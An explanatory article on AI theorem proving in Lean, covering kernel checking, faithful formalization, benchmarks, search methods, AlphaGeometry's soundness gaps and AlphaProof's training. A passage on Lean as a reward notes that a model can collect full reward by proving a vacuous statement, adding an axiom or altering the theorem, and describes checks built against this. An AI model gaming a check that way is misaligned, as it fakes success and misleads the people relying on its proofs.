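# Proving theorems with AI and Lean, from Olympiad geometry to physics

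## How Lean checks a proof and how AI systems look for one

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs as code. A computer checks the proofs much as a compiler checks a program. Software of this kind is called a proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover; other examples are Isabelle, Rocq and Agda. For decades the people who used proof assistants wrote the proofs themselves, including steps that a textbook would skip, and few physicists thought the work worthwhile. AI systems now write many of these proofs, which makes checked proofs practical for ordinary research in physics as well as in mathematics. Researchers therefore have more reason to know exactly what Lean guarantees when it accepts a proof.

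### Proofs as terms

Every object in Lean has a type, the kind of thing it is. Writing `m : ℝ` declares that m is a term of type ℝ, the real numbers. Logical statements are also types, and their terms are their proofs. Proving that m is positive means constructing a term `h : 0 < m`, and a program checks the proof by verifying that h has that type. An implication from p to q is the type of functions that turn any proof of p into a proof of q. In an example from Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Propositions and Proofs*, h is a proof of "p and q". Then `h.left` proves p, `h.right` proves q, and combining them in the opposite order, as `⟨h.right, h.left⟩`, gives a proof of "q and p".

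Longer proofs would be tedious to write this way, so people use tactics, which are commands that carry out or automate one step. While someone works on a proof, Lean displays the remaining goals and the hypotheses available for each. A tactic either fails or replaces a goal with zero or more new ones, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. Meanwhile, the tactics build a term, which Lean passes to its kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery for building expressions in Lean's logic and checking them.

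The kernel is small so that nothing around it has to be reliable. The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs* explains that a bug in a tactic can cause a baffling error message but not a false theorem, because the kernel checks whatever term the tactic produced. The same check applies to terms produced by a language model.

Lean's rules also make any two proofs of the same statement interchangeable, so a long, ugly, machine-written proof supports later results just as well as an elegant one. But changing the definition of energy changes the meaning of every theorem about energy, perhaps without changing the theorem's text. A physicist can therefore often skip reading an AI-written proof but needs to read any AI-written definitions.

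### A particle with positive mass

In *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) work through a proof that kinetic energy is never negative, which is short enough to follow line by line. They begin by declaring what a particle is.

```lean
structure Particle where
  mass : ℝ
  velocity : ℝ
  mass_pos : 0 < mass
```

The first two fields are numbers. The third, `mass_pos`, is a proof that the mass is positive, so nobody can construct a `Particle` without supplying one. This particle moves in one dimension and has no charge or spin. Its kinetic energy is the usual ½mv²:

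```lean
noncomputable def kineticEnergy (p : Particle) : ℝ :=
  1 / 2 * p.mass * p.velocity ^ 2
```

The word `noncomputable` only stops Lean from generating a runnable program from the definition. The theorem is that `0 ≤ kineticEnergy p` for every particle p, and three tactics prove it. After each tactic, Lean displays the following.

| Tactic | Hypotheses available | Goal that remains |
|---|---|---|
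| (start) | `p : Particle` | `0 ≤ kineticEnergy p` |
| `unfold kineticEnergy` | `p : Particle` | `0 ≤ 1 / 2 * p.mass * p.velocity ^ 2` |
| `have hm := p.mass_pos` | `p : Particle`, `hm : 0 < p.mass` | `0 ≤ 1 / 2 * p.mass * p.velocity ^ 2` |
| `positivity` | | none |

The first tactic replaces the name `kineticEnergy` with its formula. The second leaves the goal unchanged and extracts the positive-mass condition from the structure, naming it `hm` so that later steps can use it. The third automates proofs of inequalities like this one. Since ½ is positive, the mass is positive by `hm`, and a squared real number is never negative, the product is never negative. The kernel then checks the resulting term against the theorem.

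The theorem depends on the `mass_pos` field. Without it, a particle could have mass −2 and velocity 1, and so kinetic energy −1. The theorem would then be false, and no sequence of tactics could prove it.

### Three questions about a checked theorem

Krippendorf and colleagues use the example to separate three questions, of which Lean checks only the first: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether that statement expresses what its author meant, and whether its assumptions fit the physical system.

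A proof can pass the kernel's check even when the theorem doesn't mean what was intended. If the ½ in the definition of kinetic energy is changed to 7, the same three tactics still prove the theorem, but it is now about a quantity that is not kinetic energy. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the claim in words it stands for, so this one is no longer faithful. A worse failure is a vacuous statement, which can be proved only because it leaves out or assumes what should be shown. For example, someone could add `0 ≤ kineticEnergy p` to the theorem's hypotheses and prove the conclusion by repeating the hypothesis. The structure could also require a mass both above and below zero. No such particle exists, so every claim about such particles can be proved.

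People can gather evidence about faithfulness, but they can't be certain of it. Krippendorf and colleagues recommend checking a definition by proving lemmas about its known special cases, symmetries and limits, which act like unit tests in software. In the example, a lemma stating that the derivative of kinetic energy with respect to velocity equals mv would expose the factor of 7, since the altered formula gives 14mv.

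A Lean definition can faithfully express a formula that does not fit the physical system. Defining kinetic energy as ½mv² is correct Lean code, but for an electron at nine tenths of the speed of light, the formula gives less than a third of the actual kinetic energy. Only physical knowledge, and ultimately measurement, can establish that the model does not cover this case.

### Placeholders, axioms and Mathlib

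A Lean file can compile without containing a complete proof. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Lean accepts it with a warning, which lets people sketch an argument and fill the gaps later. In the editor, blue double check marks appear beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if the theorem relies on an earlier lemma whose proof is a `sorry`. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends also running `#print axioms`, which lists everything assumed without proof in a theorem and its dependencies.

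An axiom in Lean is a statement accepted without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three: one makes two statements equal if they imply each other, one governs the construction of quotients, and one is a form of the axiom of choice. If the list of axioms a proof uses also includes `sorryAx`, there is a gap in the proof or in something it relies on. Any other name usually means someone has added an assumption of their own, and Lean cannot check whether the addition is consistent. Lean's *Axioms* demonstrates the danger by declaring a false statement as an axiom and deriving 2 = 5 from it.

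This matters for physics, which relies on many unproved assumptions. Krippendorf and colleagues advise writing them as hypotheses of a theorem or as conditions on a structure, as `mass_pos` is. Each theorem then states its assumptions, and a reader who rejects one has to reject only the theorems that list it. An assumption declared with the `axiom` command is available to every later proof in the development, and two conflicting axioms can make all of those proofs unreliable.

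Lean's developers say unreviewed AI-generated proofs should be checked the same way as deliberately misleading ones, and they recommend tools that re-check both kinds in isolation.

Most proofs build on existing work. Mathlib, the community-reviewed library of mathematics written in Lean, held 137,019 definitions and 289,120 theorems from 772 contributors on 24 September 2026, according to Krippendorf and colleagues. Reviewers judge how general each contribution is and how well it fits the rest of the library, which the kernel cannot do. The kinetic-energy proof uses Mathlib's real numbers and its `positivity` tactic. Physics has a much smaller counterpart, Physlib.

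### What an AI system has to produce

Turning a piece of physics into checked Lean code takes two steps, autoformalization and proof synthesis. Autoformalization translates ordinary mathematical or physical text into Lean; *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) is an early example. Proof synthesis finds a proof once the formal statement exists. *Construction-Verification* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines this task formally. Given a proposition P and a context Γ of definitions and assumptions, find a term t such that Γ ⊢ t : P. In practice, the prover receives a theorem that ends in `sorry` and has to replace that word with a proof.

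Lean reports errors in a proof, so a system attempting proof synthesis can discover its own mistakes. Autoformalization has no comparable check, because code can compile even when it misstates the original text. In the typical mistakes that Krippendorf and colleagues describe, a model defines a narrower object than the text intended or adds an assumption that makes the derivation easier.

Most published scores are for proof synthesis, mainly on two sets of competition problems. *MiniF2F* (2021) has 488 problems, from school contests up to the International Mathematical Olympiad, stated formally in several proof languages. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is harder. It contains hand-formalized problems from the main North American undergraduate competition, and its Lean version now has 672. The best systems have little room to improve on either set. Yang and colleagues put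 the leading provers near 100% on miniF2F. In 2024, provers could solve only a handful of the PutnamBench problems, but by 25 August 2026 Aleph, a prover built by the company Logical Intelligence, had solved all 672.

Even in these benchmarks, where humans wrote the Lean statements, some statements don't faithfully express the original problems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) identifies 16 problems that were unprovable as written because of errors such as a missing bracket or the wrong Mathlib function. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), the system found mismatches between the English and the Lean in 28 PutnamBench problems while working towards its full score, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28 corrections.

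Scores usually come as pass@k, the share of problems solved when a system gets k independent attempts at each. Researchers often make a larger number of attempts, n, count the c that succeed, and work out the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 50 attempts at a problem and 5 successes, pass@10 is 0.69. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ gives 0.65, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that it consistently underestimates pass@k. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

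The k in pass@k is a poor measure of effort. In a single attempt at a problem, Aleph called Lean 2,538 times on average, and 37,061 times in one case. A pass@1 score for such a system measures something very different from a pass@1 score for a model that writes one answer and stops.

### Three ways of searching

In the simplest method, a language model reads the formal statement and writes the whole proof at once, and Lean then compiles it. If the proof fails, the system discards it and starts again without using any information about what went wrong. Specialised provers, which are language models trained specifically to write Lean proofs, have mostly worked this way. The method takes a great many attempts. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the January 2026 leaderboard, on which DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved 47 of the PutnamBench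 problems with 1,024 attempts at each.

Tree search builds a proof one tactic at a time. Hsiang, George and colleagues (2026) describe it in *LeanDojo-v2* as a walk on a graph, where each set of remaining goals is a node and each tactic is an edge to the next node. The walk ends at a node with no goals left. A language model suggests tactics, Lean runs them, and a search algorithm decides which node to extend next. In the kinetic-energy proof, a search might try `positivity` straight after `unfold`. This would fail because no hypothesis yet gives the sign of the mass. The goal would stay the same, and the search would try another tactic, perhaps `have hm := p.mass_pos`, after which `positivity` succeeds. A wrong step wastes one tactic rather than an entire proof. But the number of possible paths grows enormously with the length of the proof, so success depends heavily on how well the system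 guesses which nodes are promising.

An agent works more like a programmer, in a loop. It writes a proof, compiles it, reads the error messages and revises. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes COPRA as the earliest published example. COPRA gave the general-purpose model GPT-4 access to Lean without further training. The agent that Requena and colleagues built uses `sorry` to find out what it still has to prove. Their instructions to the model include a toy case, n + 0 = n. The first attempt leaves the goal open. The second sets up a proof by induction with a `sorry` in each branch, so that Lean will report what each branch requires. The third fills in both branches but cites a lemma by a name that Lean does not recognize, and the fourth replaces the lemma with a tactic that handles integer arithmetic automatically.

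The feedback loop makes a large difference. Requena and colleagues gave several general-purpose models 20 independent tries at each of 100 PutnamBench problems, with no feedback, and the models solved about 5%. Their agent, running Claude Opus 4.5 for up to 50 rounds, solved 54.7% of the full benchmark in one run per problem. The problem sets and settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but experiments on the same 100 problems also showed gains. Compiler feedback helped most, followed by a memory of earlier attempts and then a tool for searching Mathlib.

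Systems often combine these methods. *OProver* (2026) lists DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 under both tree search and whole-proof generation. Most of the leading PutnamBench systems write whole proofs and then repair them using Lean's messages.

### Lean's verdict as a reward

Lean is useful in training as well as in search. Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to favor those that scored well. Most kinds of reasoning are hard to score, because people are slow and another model may reward an argument that merely sounds right. With Lean, the score can be 1 if the proof passes and 0 if it does not, so training requires formal statements but no human grader or worked solutions.

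*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models judge proofs in place of Lean. It presents 250 pairs of proofs, one correct and one incorrect, in both orders, and gives credit only when the model chooses the correct proof both times. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 59.8%. The best specialised prover scored 24.4%, about the 25% expected from random guessing, so it was poor at judging proofs despite its skill at writing them.

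A pass-or-fail score ignores partial progress. A proof that fails only on its last line scores zero, the same as gibberish, and a model learns nothing from problems it never fully solves. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) gets a more detailed signal from the same checker. Lean marks the individual tactics that fail, so those that run without error can count as verified steps even when the whole proof fails.

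Neither kind of score measures faithfulness. A model can earn the full reward by proving a vacuous statement, adding an axiom or altering the theorem, unless someone has built a check against it. Requena and colleagues guard against the same loopholes in their agent, which does no training. Their software rejects any proof with a `sorry` or an added axiom, and a second language model then reads each proof that compiles, mainly to check that the agent hasn't changed the theorem.

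## AlphaGeometry, a language model paired with a geometry engine

AlphaGeometry proves Olympiad problems in plane geometry. It uses its own language for stating problems and its own engine for deducing facts, rather than Lean, and no kernel checks the result. Trinh, Wu and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and New York University, introduced it in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Nature, January 2024). They avoided Lean because most Olympiad geometry problems would have needed a lot of groundwork to state there, and because very few geometry proofs existed in Lean for a model to learn from.

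The language's only objects are points, and nine predicates describe how they relate. For example, `cong a b c d` means that segments AB and CD have equal length, `coll a b c` means that A, B and C lie on a line, and `cyclic a b c d` means that A, B, C and D lie on a circle. Angles are directed, meaning that the angle between two lines is the counterclockwise turn that takes the first line to the second.

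### An isosceles triangle

Trinh and colleagues illustrate the system with a school problem, proving that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC with AB = AC. In AlphaGeometry's language, the premises are `triangle a b c; a b = a c` and the goal is `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, which means that the angle from BA to BC equals the angle from CB to CA.

The engine runs first and derives everything it can from the premises, but it doesn't reach the goal. Given the problem, the language model then proposes one new point, the midpoint D of BC. This gives the engine two more facts, that BD = DC and that B, D and C lie on a line. On its second run, the engine compares triangles ABD and ACD. Since AB = AC, BD = DC and the triangles share the side AD, the angles ABD and ACD are equal. D lies on BC, so these are the angles at B and C, which completes the proof.

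Harder problems take several rounds of this loop. The engine makes every deduction, so a useless suggestion from the model only wastes time. Good suggestions are hard to find because one could add unlimited points. AlphaGeometry therefore keeps up to 512 promising sequences of constructions at once, tries 32 continuations of each, and stops after 16 rounds.

The engine itself alternates between two methods. One applies geometric rules of the form P₁(x), …, Pₖ(x) ⇒ Q(x), where x stands for a set of points. The other is linear algebra. Let s(AB) be the angle between line AB and the horizontal. Then the statement that angles ABC and XYZ are equal becomes

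s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ)

The engine also makes ratios linear by taking logarithms, so AB : CD = EF : GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. It collects all such equations in a matrix and uses Gaussian elimination to find new equalities. For example, suppose a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d. The first equation gives a + c = 2b and the second a + c = 2d, so b = d, which the engine can then use in its geometric rules. The engine stops when neither method finds anything new, usually within seconds.

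### Training examples without human proofs

The language model learned from problems the engine had generated. The software drew nearly a billion random sets of premises, building each figure one object at a time so that the premises could not contradict each other. The engine then derived all the consequences it could. For each conclusion, a traceback procedure worked backwards through the deductions to find the premises and steps needed to prove it.

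Traceback also showed which points were auxiliary. In one example, the engine had proved that HA is perpendicular to BC using two points, D and E, that aren't needed to construct those lines. The software moved the construction of D and E from the problem into the proof. In the resulting training example, the problem omits the two points and the solution begins by adding them.

Generating the data took 72 hours on 100,000 processors and produced about 100 million distinct theorems with proofs. About 9 million of them contained an auxiliary construction. The model trained first on the whole set and then on those 9 million. None of the Olympiad problems used for testing appeared in the data.

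### The score in 2024

The test consisted of 30 problems that the language could express, adapted from International Mathematical Olympiads (IMOs) held since 2000. AlphaGeometry solved 25. The average gold medalist scored 25.9 and the average silver medalist 22.9, counting partial marks as fractions of a problem. Trinh and colleagues also tested reduced versions of the system.

| System | Solved, of 30 |
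|---|---|
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Rules and algebra | 14 |
| Rules and algebra, auxiliary points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Rules and algebra, auxiliary points from hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry without the first training stage | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without the second training stage | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Adding algebra to the deduction rules doubled the number of problems solved, and adding the language model solved 11 more. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems when it was trained on a fifth of the data, or when its search kept 8 sequences instead of 512. The language model made less difference on a broader set of 231 problems, where AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the engine with hand-written heuristics solved 92.2%.

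The comparison with medalists is loose, because contestants read the original problems and AlphaGeometry received translations that a person had prepared. In *AlphaGeometry* (2024), a thread that van Doorn started on the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Heather Macbeth put the score at about 21 of 32. Two translations left out one direction of an "if and only if", a third supplied an object that contestants had to find, and in a fourth case the system solved only half of the problem. Macbeth also listed five omitted problems that AlphaGeometry's language could plausibly express. She still thought the result was impressive.

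### AlphaGeometry2

A year later, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) described a successor in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. Its language adds questions about the size of an angle, linear equations between several angles or lengths, and statements about what happens as a point moves, none of which the first version could express. It also allows points that satisfy more than two conditions, such as the incenter I of a triangle (the center of its inscribed circle) with the extra requirement IA = 2IB. Intersecting lines and circles in order is not enough to draw such a figure, so the software searches numerically for coordinates that satisfy all the conditions.

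With these changes, the language could express 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. It still could not express problems involving solid geometry, inequalities, nonlinear equations or an arbitrary number of points.

The new engine can also reason about a point that has two names. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the task is to show that X lies on a circle ω. It may be easier to construct a point X′ where a meets ω and prove that X′ lies on b. Then X and X′ are the same point, so X lies on ω. A faster algorithm, partly rewritten in C++, cut the engine's average running time on a set of 25 problems from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4 seconds. The language model, now based on Google's Gemini, was trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems. Several searches ran in parallel and shared proven facts.

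AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 (84%) of the 50 formal problems that the researchers made from all 45 IMO geometry problems of those years. The first version had solved 27, and the average gold medalist scored 40.9.

One of the 42 was Problem 4 of the 2024 Olympiad. The goal is to show that, in a triangle ABC with incenter I, the angles KIL and YPX add up to 180°, where K and L are midpoints of two sides and P, X and Y are further constructed points. The original language could not express such a sum. AlphaGeometry2 added one point, E, on line BI so that angle AEB is 90°. This makes triangle ABE similar to YBI, and ALE similar to IPC, which relates L to the rest of the figure. The engine could then finish the proof using only equal angles and ratios. AlphaGeometry2 found the solution within 30 seconds, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, awarded it the full seven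 points.

Solving the problem contributed to a joint silver-medal score with AlphaProof, which worked in Lean. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the AlphaProof paper, Mathlib's geometry then had gaps around basic notions such as incircles and congruence, which made many Olympiad problems impractical even to state.

### Solvers without a neural network

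An algebraic procedure that the mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published in 1978 proves many geometry theorems without a language model. Wu's method gives every point coordinates, writes the premises and the goal as polynomials, and checks by repeated division whether the goal follows.

The isosceles triangle is small enough to do by hand. Put B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (x, y). The premise AB = AC becomes h = 0, where h = c(2x − c). Equal angles at B and C require y/x = y/(c − x), which becomes g = 0, where g = y(c − 2x). The two polynomials satisfy

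c · g = −y · h

so if h is zero, then c · g is zero as well. The goal follows unless c = 0, which would put B and C in the same place. The method has therefore proved the theorem and also found the special position in which the proof fails.

Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, ran it again on a laptop and solved 15, all but one within five seconds. They could translate only 26 of the problems into their software. Adding AlphaGeometry's engine, without its language model, brought the total to 21. AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of the 15, so the full system and Wu's method together solved 27, more than the average gold medalist.

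The combination that solved 21 problems was partly new, though Sinha and colleagues describe it as classic. The algebraic half of AlphaGeometry's engine dates from 2024 and accounted for 7 of the 14 problems the engine solved. Wu's method produces pages of polynomial algebra from which a reader learns little about why a theorem holds.

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) posed a more direct challenge in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, keeping the loop but replacing the language model. Adding points at random, with a faster engine, solved 25 of the 30 problems. Their full system, HAGeo, searches a numerical drawing for points that lie on a line or circle for no obvious reason. For instance, if the midpoint of AH lies on a circle through three other points, HAGeo may add that midpoint. It solved 28 of the 30 problems without a neural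 network.

On a harder set of 409 problems, Duan and colleagues measured solve rates of 43.3% for AlphaGeometry, 49.9% for random points and 64.3% for HAGeo, which rose to 70.2% with four times as many attempts. They ran AlphaGeometry with a much smaller search than the original, and their own engine is about twenty times faster and can handle two names for one point. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the value of the language model, but it does show that a good engine and many attempts can solve most of these problems without a language model. AlphaGeometry2 also depends on many attempts. When its model gave its single most likely answer, with no search, it solved 2 of the 26 problems that need auxiliary points.

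Training a model for the task can still help. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on just 100,000 synthetic problems. Its solver often found different auxiliary points from AlphaGeometry's and reached a proof in fewer steps. Asking GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two older general models, for auxiliary points brought only modest gains, mostly on problems that needed at most one.

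All these scores are now out of date. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts how systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad by writing their proofs in ordinary language, without a geometry engine.

### What takes the place of the kernel

Anyone relying on an AlphaGeometry proof has to trust the translation of the problem, the list of rules, the engine's code and a drawing. Researchers have found problems with three of these four.

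The translation can lose part of the problem, leaving a formal statement that is not faithful in the sense used for Lean. In Problem 2 of the 2002 Olympiad, a point is the incenter of a triangle only because an angle is less than 120°. Without that condition, it could be an excenter, the center of a circle that touches one side from outside. Myers pointed out in van Doorn's thread that a contestant who ignored the condition could get at most six of the seven points. Trieu Trinh, the paper's first author, replied that the engine's rules cannot express inequalities, so the translated conclusion is only that the point is an incenter or an excenter.

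AlphaGeometry's code contained rules that users could not see. In *Newclid*, Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the engine from roughly 16,000 lines of tangled code. They found deductions that were missing from the published list of rules, and proof steps with no stated justification. Duan and colleagues found an error in the published proof for Problem 1 of the 2020 IMO, where the ninth step assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. They therefore credit AlphaGeometry with 24 solved problems instead of 25. They had an IMO gold medalist check their own system's proofs by hand.

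Many of AlphaGeometry's rules hold only if certain points are distinct, if three points do not lie on a line, or if two triangles have the same orientation, meaning that their corners run the same way round. AlphaGeometry checks these conditions in a single figure, with coordinates chosen partly at random, but does not prove them. If three points do not lie on a line in that figure, they usually do so only in exceptional positions, and the theorem at worst needs an extra condition. The check is less reliable for orientation, because moving a triangle's corner across the opposite side reverses the orientation for a whole range of positions, and a single figure shows only one of the two cases.

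Sicca and colleagues give an example from Problem 2 of the 2009 Olympiad. The proof adds a point D where two circles meet. Two circles usually meet at two points, and the program picked one at random. With the other point, a later step of the proof is false. One suitable choice of D would be enough to prove the theorem, but the written proof doesn't specify which point to use. Newclid and AlphaGeometry2 now print orientation checks as explicit steps, so readers can see them, but both programs still get the results of these checks from a figure.

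In 2025 a user of the Lean forum went further, alleging in *AlphaGeometry doesn't have a secure foundation* that some of the geometric rules were wrong. The user withdrew that charge after realizing they had misread the predicate for equal angles, but the complaint about orientation stood. *Euclean* (2026) cites the thread as documentation of soundness problems in AlphaGeometry's language, but only the complaint about orientation fits that description.

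*Euclean* states geometry problems in Lean with Mathlib's own definitions, so that the kernel can check the proofs and every special position has to appear in the statement. In one example with three equilateral triangles, the task is to find the length BA, given that D, A and B lie on a line in that order. The answer is 11, but the same lengths would give 13 if B were on the same side of A as D. A diagram would show this order without stating it in words, whereas the Lean statement includes the hypothesis that A lies strictly between D and B.

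Writing such hypotheses is difficult for an AI system. Graduate students checked Euclean's translations of 180 competition problems and found the first attempt faithful in 49% of cases. The researchers also gave 100 random statements from their larger collection to Aristotle, a strong Lean prover. It proved 25 and left 19 open, and the other 56 were false or had become trivial through mistranslation. Moving geometry into Lean removes the need to trust the engine and the drawing, but somebody still has to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

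### Why the method has stayed in geometry

Trinh and colleagues list what the method would need in another subject: formal definitions of the subject's objects, a way to generate random premises, an engine that derives their consequences, and a traceback procedure for that engine. Plane geometry meets these needs unusually well. A fixed set of points has only finitely many relations that the language can express, so the engine can derive every relation its rules allow and then stop. Decades of earlier work had also produced a list of rules that covers a large part of Olympiad geometry.

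Even within geometry, AlphaGeometry's coverage is narrow. It could not use Pythagoras' theorem because it had no way to represent the numerical length of a segment. Among the Olympiad problems that AlphaGeometry2 can state but did not solve, two call for techniques its engine lacks, such as inversion and projective geometry.

Most of physics has no engine comparable to AlphaGeometry's. A derivation in mechanics or quantum theory may introduce a new function, an approximation or a limit, and a program can't list every consequence of a few premises in seconds. Random premises would be of little use without a program that could work out what follows from them. Lean doesn't need such an engine, because its kernel only checks proofs that a person or program has already found.

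## AlphaProof, reinforcement learning in Lean

AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that learned to prove theorems in Lean by trial and error. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues explained how it works in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Nature, November 2025).

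AlphaProof's design comes from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. In AlphaProof, a tactic is a move, and a proof that Lean accepts is a win. Every game of chess begins from the same position, and self-play reaches the other positions from there, but mathematics has no such starting position. A system that learns by proving statements therefore needs a large supply of them, and people had written far too few in Lean.

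### A million problems, 80 million statements

Hubert and colleagues collected about a million mathematical problems in ordinary language and trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate them into Lean. To create the training data, Lean experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand, from pre-algebra up to Olympiad level, and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini then wrote similar explanations for the others. This gave roughly 7,000 training examples, each with a problem, an explanation and a Lean statement.

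The team used the resulting translator to make more examples. The translator worked on problems that already had an expert's Lean version, and a low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove each translation equivalent to the expert's version. The team added the translations that passed to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples. This test can accept a wrong translation, because if AlphaProof can prove both statements separately, it can also prove them equivalent, even if they mean quite different things. With little computing power, this should happen mainly on easy problems.

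To get from one million problems to 80 million statements, the team generated many translations of each problem and repeated the process as the translator improved. A theorem has to assert something, so for problems of the "find all n" type they inserted plausible answers. The whole effort took about 100,000 TPU-days. (A TPU is Google's AI chip, and a TPU-day is one chip running for a day.)

Many of the translations were wrong. A panel of about three Lean experts judged the final translator on 50 Olympiad problems and found 60% of its statements correct. The rate was 81.3% in algebra and 76.9% in number theory, but only 33.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements. These figures are from after some filtering, such as voting among several attempts.

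A mistranslated statement is still useful for training, because AlphaProof only has to prove or disprove the Lean statement, even if it differs from the original problem. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n, and the translation leaves out the "+ n". The Lean statement now claims that n² is always even. AlphaProof can disprove this by taking n = 1, and finding a counterexample is good practice. Lean checks disproofs as reliably as it checks proofs.

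This works only for training. Anyone who wants the answer to the original problem still needs a faithful translation.

### Choosing the next tactic

A neural network with 3 billion parameters guides the search. It takes the goals and hypotheses that Lean displays at some point in a proof and outputs a policy, which is a list of tactics to try, and a value, which is an estimate of how far the proof is from complete. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, so a value of −5 means that about five tactics remain.

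Before reinforcement learning, the network first trained on 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) of code and mathematical text, from which the team had removed all Lean code. It then trained on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, each pairing the state of a proof with the tactic that a person used there.

During a search, AlphaProof builds a tree whose nodes are proof states. Each round starts at the theorem and moves down the tree, choosing at every state s the tactic a with the highest score:

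Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)

Q turns the estimated distance into a number between 0 and 1. If k tactics remain, Q is 0.99^(k − 1), so Q is 1 when one tactic remains and 0.61 when fifty remain. The rest of the formula favors tactics that the search has tried less often. N(s, a) counts the visits to tactic a, N(s) counts the visits to all tactics at that state, and c(s) is a weight that grows slowly with the number of visits. The policy gives tactic a the probability π(a | s). According to the supplement to the AlphaProof paper, τ is 200, which makes these probabilities nearly equal. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0.997 and a probability of 0.001 becomes 0.966. The policy therefore matters mainly because it determines which tactics enter the tree.

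When the search reaches a new state, the network proposes six tactics and Lean runs them. The software discards any that fail and merges those that lead to the same state. The network later proposes more tactics for states that the search visits often. Because AlphaProof has no opponent, it doesn't have to commit to a move as a chess program does, so it keeps one tree for the whole attempt and can return to any part of it.

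Some of the proofs it finds are very short. Problem 2 of the 2020 Olympiad concerns real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1

AlphaProof's solution applies a Mathlib theorem about weighted averages, which implies that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². It then calls `nlinarith`, a tactic that proves inequalities by multiplying known ones together, and supplies the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a as hints. Lean can check this proof in full, but a student reading it would not learn why the last inequality holds, because the tactic doesn't display the remaining algebra.

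### Proofs that split into several goals

One tactic can leave several goals. To prove "p and q", for instance, AlphaProof has to prove both p and q. This complicates the search, because only one of the available tactics has to work, but every goal that tactic leaves needs a proof.

AlphaProof gives each of these goals its own branch. It replaces Q with 1 − Q in the formula so that the search concentrates on the unproved goal that looks hardest. This is sensible because time spent on the easy goals is wasted if the hard one turns out to be impossible.

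The value of a split depends only on its longest branch. A split into two branches of five tactics scores −5, while a split into branches of three and seven scores −7, though both need ten tactics in total. Hubert and colleagues point out that this encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

To isolate one goal, the software temporarily fills the others with a placeholder like `sorry`. To switch from proving a statement to disproving it, the software uses a private axiom that derives any statement from its own negation. As a safeguard, the standard Lean program recompiles the finished proof or disproof, and another command confirms that it relies only on Lean's three usual axioms.

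### Practice at proving and disproving

For each training attempt, a program called the matchmaker picks a statement and decides at random, with even odds, whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove it. Nobody knows which of the 80 million statements are true, so if AlphaProof only tried to prove them, it would waste the time it spent on false ones. A successful disproof supplies new training examples and removes the statement from the pool.

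The matchmaker gives more weight to statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. Statements that AlphaProof keeps failing to solve get a tenth of the normal weight, and those it has proved twelve times in a row get a thousandth. A first attempt lasts at most 250 rounds of search, and repeated failures raise the limit to as many as 16,000. The network then trains on some of the human steps from Mathlib and on the steps of successful proofs and disproofs, but not on failed attempts.

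This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. By the end, only a fraction of the statements remained undecided. AlphaProof had also become more efficient, and its final version solved about 30% of a set of past Olympiad problems with only 300 rounds of search. Earlier versions could not solve that many even with far more rounds.

### Training again on one hard problem

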